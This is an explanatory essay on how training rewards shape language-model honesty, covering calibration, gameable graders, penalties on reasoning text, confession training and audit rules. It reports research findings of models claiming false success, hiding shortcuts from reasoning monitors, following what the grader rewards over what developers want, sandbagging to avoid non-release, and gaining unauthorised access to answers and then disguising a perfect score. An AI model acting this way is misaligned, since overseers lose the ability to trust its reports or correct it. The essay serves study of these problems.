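| OpenAI, in its published rules for model behaviour (December 2025) | Ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one | Gives no numbers, so it fits almost any threshold |
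| Humanity's Last Exam | Reports calibration error as well as accuracy | Accuracy remains the main score |

Calibration error isn't a substitute for a penalty on wrong answers. As Kalai and colleagues note, a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its users still have to read the false answers. Developers also still often report accuracy as the main result on SimpleQA, although its creators didn't intend that. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example.

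More recent models can still have wide factual knowledge yet rarely abstain when they lack the answer. Live in the Future, a technology website, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set a record of 57% accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. On questions beyond its knowledge, it gave a confident wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten. The test can't show which part of training caused this behaviour.

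Public test scores also don't show what a company rewarded in training. A developer can publish a net score and still train with right-or-wrong rewards, or do the reverse. To judge the incentive, outsiders would need to know how much reward "I don't know" earned compared with a wrong answer, on which questions, and how heavily this counted relative to rewards for pleasing users. Neither Anthropic's net score nor OpenAI's ranking provides that information. A smaller company, TypeSafe, says it trained its model Jev with "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions", but *Narrow Decision Models* notes that the details aren't public.

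### Where checking runs out

Most requests to a chatbot, such as for advice on whether to leave a job or comments on a poem, have no answer key that a program could check the reply against. Even a factual request can be hard to score if the reply is long. Suppose a model writes a biography with 20 statements, each with an independent 95% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is about 36%. If the grader treats the biography as one answer and sets a confidence threshold of 75%, the model should refuse to write it, although on average 19 of the 20 statements would be right. Scoring each statement separately would solve this, but somebody would have to divide the text into statements and check each one.

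When a question has no answer key, developers usually rely on human preferences or another model's judgment, which are both audience rewards. A model trained on both kinds of question may learn to be careful with arithmetic but to flatter users about their poems. Its carefulness might instead carry over to the poems. The calibration experiments described here used questions with known answers, so they can't show which happens.

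It is also unclear whether a calibrated number leads to honest prose. Damani and colleagues' model gives its confidence in a separate field after its answer. If a company shows users only the answer, they see about as many false statements as before, since accuracy hardly changed. The company would have to choose to hide low-confidence answers or add a warning. Putting the number in the sentence can sound absurd, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of a model that is "1/365 certain" of somebody's birthday. People express doubt in other ways, such as leaving out a detail, saying "probably" or asking a question, and a reward based on the number doesn't teach a model any of these.

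Checkers also make mistakes, and models can learn to exploit them during training. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language models used as graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. Accepting these answers rewards elaborate bluffing. The problem can arise even when the grader only has to check a simple prediction. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model to predict which of two research ideas would work better. In early runs, the model consistently gamed the reward and produced incomplete reasoning. The researchers responded by first training it to imitate examples of complete reasoning.

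Damani and colleagues took precautions against faulty checking. For mathematics, they kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. On HotpotQA, the program accepted only an exact match, so "NYC" would fail if the answer key said "New York City".

Adding a calibration reward doesn't correct for a faulty checker, because the model learns to predict the checker's verdict. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being true, and the checker accepts every true answer but also 30% of false ones. The probability that the checker accepts this answer is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 58%, so the model gets the most reward on average by stating 58% confidence. Its record would look perfectly calibrated to anyone who used the same checker.

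## Rewarding a model's reports about its own conduct

People also ask models about their own work. Someone who gives a model a coding job wants to know whether it ran the tests, how it reached its solution and whether it followed her instructions. The grader often has little evidence besides the model's report.

Suppose a model can fix half of the bugs it receives. The grader reads only its closing summary and gives 1 point for "fixed, all tests pass" and nothing for "I couldn't fix it". A model that reports honestly averages 0.5 points, and one that always claims success averages 1. If the grader also reruns the tests for one job in ten, a false claim still earns the point nine times out of ten. An honest admission scores higher on average only if the grader deducts more than 9 points for each false claim it catches.

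Research reports raise the same problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which AI agents tried to invent a method for training language models. Epoch compared their results with a recent human method that the models had never seen. After using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but the agents overstated their findings in their write-ups. They may have misread their own experiments rather than lied, but a grader who saw only the write-ups would have rewarded the exaggeration in either case.

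### Penalties on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts, such as code that passes the tests without doing the job. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), a monitor in OpenAI research from 2025 detected 60% of one kind of cheating when given only a model's actions, and 95% when also given its reasoning.

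However, a model's reasoning is an incomplete record of what influenced its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers put hints about the answer into the questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

Penalising the reasoning can make it even less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% during the run, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

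The model also seems to have taken more shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), explains the 61% as a fall in the frequency of words related to shortcuts. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same percentage, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The ones the model didn't mention would have increased from 11 to 46, while the ones it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only the words would have thought that shortcuts had fallen by more than half.

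A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of the reasoning, but only the second keeps the reward for passing the tests. Training makes high-scoring attempts more likely, so the model can stop mentioning shortcuts without any plan to conceal them. In a similar run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The run was small and not part of any released model's training, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Naru News reports that in the OpenAI research from 2025, a model whose reasoning was penalised also stopped writing about cheating. Unlike in Google's run, the cheating became less common, but it didn't stop.

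Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Not penalising it keeps the reasoning useful as evidence, but also means nothing directly rewards the model for making it honest.

### Siding with the grader

A model rewarded for honest reports may learn to be honest, or it may learn to report whatever its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards honesty, both habits produce the same reports, so an ordinary test can't show which one the model learned.

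In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, separated the effect of what a model believes its grader rewards from the effect of what it believes company leaders want. They trained two copies of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers repeated the experiment with versions of o3 from early and late in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

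| What the model learned from the documents | Broke its promise, early version | Broke its promise, late version |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | 24% | 9% |

Both versions broke their promise more often in the first case, whereas a model that followed the company's leadership would have done so more often in the second. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training, and the late version often stated this choice openly in its reasoning.

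Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with morally neutral preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. As training went on, o3 increasingly chose the grader's preference over that of users or developers, on average across 14 coding tests. When the documents set users against developers instead, the result changed comparatively little. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, with rewards for cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

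The researchers taught these beliefs through training because a capable model may recognise that a preference stated in its instructions is part of a test. In one such test, a model chose the users' preference over the grader's and explained that graders would reward this choice.

The late version of o3 shows what training on task rewards alone can produce, but companies add safety training before they release a model, and the trend appeared only on some tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) still gives a general reason to expect the trend. Its mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across many tasks. Working out what the grader rewards can help on any task, unlike a trick for passing one set of tests.

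### Confessions

Most training combines many aims in one reward, so a model that admits a fault may lose points for having committed it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately. After the model answers, it is asked for a second report, called a confession, that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything that was unclear. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and the score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a test therefore keeps its reward for passing and earns more by admitting that it cheated.

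*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to explain why the model wouldn't also deceive the grader that scores its confession. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance. The model earns more reward on average by using the trick. Denying the trick in the confession might also succeed 50% of the time, but an honest admission is easy to write and check because the model can point to the trick. If the grader accepts more than half of honest admissions, the model earns more by admitting the trick. The method can therefore work even if the confession grader is as easy to fool as the task grader.

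OpenAI tested this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking and a deliberately weak grader. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. During training, the grader became worse at spotting failures in the main answers. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, until they reported nearly all of its failures.

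Across tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all answers, so it doesn't show what share of its violations the model left unconfessed. That share would be about 9% if the model broke its instructions in half of its answers, and 22% if it did so in a fifth.

OpenAI found that when a confession missed a violation, the cause was nearly always confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. Those confessions were honest even though they were false, so rewarding honesty can't correct them.

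Barak and colleagues later compared the model's confessions before and after an improved version of the training. When the model had broken an instruction, training made it more likely to say so plainly instead of reporting that it was unsure. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, because the model usually reported this correctly from the start.

One test produced worse results after training. The model had learned that its developers wouldn't release it if it scored above 50%, and it gave wrong answers on purpose. In most of the cases counted as failures to confess, it admitted the wrong answers but didn't explain that they were meant to keep its score below the limit. Like the newspaper stories about unemployment, such a confession can be accurate in every sentence but omit what the reader most needs to know.

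Confessions also cover only a fixed list of things developers ask about. Barak and colleagues note that a model's free-form reasoning may reveal a problem that nobody had thought of. In many of their comparisons, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the reasoning. Those comparisons didn't suit confessions well, since they mostly measured whether a hint or bias had influenced the model, rather than whether it had broken an instruction. But confessions still work when a model writes no reasoning.

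A model can admit a fault without losing reward only as long as developers keep the two rewards separate. If a company later chose between versions of a model by counting confessed faults, it would favour the one that confessed least, much as the editor favoured gloomy columnists. The main answer and the confession also come from the same network, so training one could affect the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes preventing this by training a small add-on to the network to write the honest report, and switching it off while the model writes its main answer.

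### Faults the grader cannot find

A model earns more by confessing only if the grader is more likely to accept a true admission than a false denial. For a crude trick, the grader might accept 95% of true admissions and 50% of false denials, so confessing earns more. But a fault could be so subtle that the grader would miss it, and accept a false denial, 99% of the time. If the grader also wrongly rejected 5% of true admissions because it didn't understand the explanation, the model would earn more by denying the fault.

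OpenAI's confession grader doesn't know whether the main answer followed the instructions. Barak and colleagues see this as an advantage, because developers can use confessions in all of a model's training, not only on tasks with known faults. But it means the grader can't reliably reward a model for admitting a fault that the grader can't confirm. The word-count experiment doesn't resolve this problem, because the grader could confirm those faults once the model had pointed them out. Developers could plant faults and reward the model for reporting them, but they would then depend on that training making the model report faults they don't know about too.

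A bonus for every admission would make silence less attractive, but it would also reward models for admitting things they hadn't done. Some models already do this without a bonus. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four traits nobody had trained it to have, including inventing citations and promoting itself, in 17.5–20% of its answers. Two Qwen models did so in 0–2.5%. Each trait had only 40 questions, so 20% is eight answers. Some of the admissions may also have been true, since an ordinary model may sometimes invent a citation.

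### Choosing what to check

Graders rarely have time to check everything a model reports, and how they choose what to check also creates an incentive. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that report, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each part of a question influenced their answer. In one example, a model is asked which of two candidates an employer is more likely to hire. A grader can test whether race affected the answer by changing the candidates' race and asking again. If the answer changes in half of these tests, the influence of race is 0.5.

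Suppose the true influence is Δ, the model reports p, and the grader estimates the influence from n tests. If the penalty is the squared difference between the report and the estimate, the model expects to lose

(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

The second term comes from chance variation in the tests, and it penalizes the model even when its report is exactly right. If the grader checks each part with a fixed probability, the model can't avoid this penalty and does best to report p = Δ. But a grader with little time may prefer to check the parts that the model described as important, and the model can then avoid the penalty by reporting that nothing mattered.

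For example, suppose two parts of a question each have an influence of 0.5, and the grader has time to check one of them with three tests.

| How the grader chooses what to check | Expected penalty for an honest report | Expected penalty for reporting 0 for both parts |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the reported influence | 0.083 | 0 |
| At random | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| At random 10% of the time, otherwise by reported influence | 0.083 | 0.033 |
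| At random 30% of the time, otherwise by reported influence | 0.083 | 0.100 |

In this example, an honest report earns more than complete silence once the grader chooses at random more than 25% of the time. If both influences were 0.9, about 4% would be enough, because the tests would vary less and the lie would be larger. Zhang and colleagues also show that a bonus for each reported part the grader checks leads to the opposite error, where a model earns more by claiming some influence for parts that had none.

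They first tested the rules on a simulated agent that always chose the report with the best expected score, using influences measured on real questions. When the grader checked parts in proportion to their reported influence, the agent gave the true influence for 63% of the parts and reported zero for the rest. It was always truthful when all checks were random, and truthful about 98% of the time when 10% were. Two other proper scoring rules gave similar results, so the rule for choosing what to check mattered more than the scoring formula.

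They then had five commercial models, from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, choose between several reports, with the expected reward shown for each. The models nearly always chose to hide the influences when the grader checked in proportion to the reports, and nearly always chose the truth when it checked at random. But the models had been instructed to pick the option with the highest reward shown, so the result mainly shows that they could follow this instruction. When the models saw only a description of the checking rule and had to work out the best report themselves, they adapted much less.

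In a longer experiment, the models received a score after every round and had to maximise their total. They hid more influences when they were checked in proportion to their reports, and the effect was clearest in the two strongest models. None of this involved training, during which a model could learn to hide influences without working out the rule.

Models also misreported when nobody had told them about a reward. On questions about social stereotypes, they often understated how much a person's identity had influenced their answers. The size of these errors depends on how the researchers changed the question, since other wordings gave noticeably different estimates for individual parts of the question.

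A similar risk applies to confessions. Barak and colleagues argue that a grader can check an admitted fault more easily than search a whole answer for problems. But if graders checked only admitted faults, a model could avoid checks by admitting nothing. Graders therefore need to examine some answers at random, whatever the model confesses.

### When rewarding truth secures honesty

Developers can't reward a model for reporting its beliefs if they don't know what it believes, but they can reward true answers. Friedl and colleagues show that this can be enough. Suppose that a perfect video replay checks the football referee's decisions and that he earns a reward for each correct one. He does best to announce whatever he thinks is most likely, even though he will sometimes be wrong. (They define honesty as giving the most likely answer, so a model that is only 70% sure of its answer can count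 as honest without mentioning its doubt.)

They prove a closer connection between honesty and truthfulness for very capable systems. If a system always has enough information to identify the right answer, and is capable enough to use it, its best guesses will always be right, so honest and truthful answers are the same.

But developers also want honest answers to questions they can't check. Suppose an engineer labels only simple code and never makes a mistake. A model that learns to report whether code is correct will get the same reward as one that learns to predict the engineer's label. Their answers will differ only later, when someone asks about code with a bug that the engineer would have missed.

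Friedl and colleagues prove that perfect feedback during training doesn't rule out the second model. If the grader would make mistakes in some situation outside training, and the training method doesn't favor any one of the systems that perform equally well, training may produce a model that predicts the grader. The theorem shows only that this can happen, not how likely it is.

The proof applies to a simplified world in which every question is about the value of one variable, such as whether the code is correct, and the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables. These assumptions may not fit a question like "Why did you choose this solution?", since the network may contain nothing that corresponds to what a person would call a reason. The result for very capable systems also requires that an answer affect nothing but the reward, which isn't the case when someone acts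 on the answer, as the hospital did with its forecasts.

The theorem doesn't rule out training methods that favor honest systems. A developer might, for example, base some of the feedback on the model's internal workings instead of only on its answers. The argument for confessions also assumes that training favors honesty. OpenAI expects this because a true account is usually easier to produce than a false one that is consistent enough to convince the grader. That is a claim about how training works in practice, and the theorem doesn't contradict it. The claim is least convincing for faults that the grader can't find, because a short denial of those is at least as easy to write as the truth.

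### Honesty as a written norm

Journalists correct their mistakes partly because their profession expects it, even when readers don't reward them. Anthropic tries to give its models a similar norm. In January 2026 it published a constitution that it uses in training its general-access Claude models. In the constitution, Anthropic explains the reasons for most of the behaviour it asks for instead of only listing rules, and it asks Claude not to tell even white lies.

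If this works, the model will be honest when nobody checks its answers. But the text has to affect the model through training, and the training method matters. If a grader scores answers by how well they follow the principles, a model can again learn to predict what the grader will accept.

The experiment with o3 offers some evidence on whether a model keeps following a norm when rewards favor breaking it. Both sets of documents discussed honesty, and after training on either set, the early version broke its promise much less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest in general. But when the late version learned that its developers wanted honesty while its grader rewarded finishing the task, it broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents.

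This is not a direct test of a constitution, because the documents told the model what the company's leadership preferred but nobody had trained it to act on that preference. Højmark and colleagues cite Schoen and colleagues (2025), who studied such training and found that its effects carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

They also cite two cases from Anthropic's reports. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their work to suit it. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". These cases show that such behaviour still occurs at a company that trains its models on written principles, but not how often it would occur without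 them.

Other experiments suggest that training a model to be honest in one kind of report can make it more honest in another. *Split Personality Training* describes a 2025 study in which researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models also became more likely to admit hidden goals that other training had given them. Anthropic separately found that training models to be more honest in ordinary conversations could improve their reports about themselves.

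Researchers could measure what written principles add by giving two copies of a model the same task rewards but training only one copy on the principles. They could then teach both copies that their grader rewards dishonesty, and compare how often each breaks a promise.
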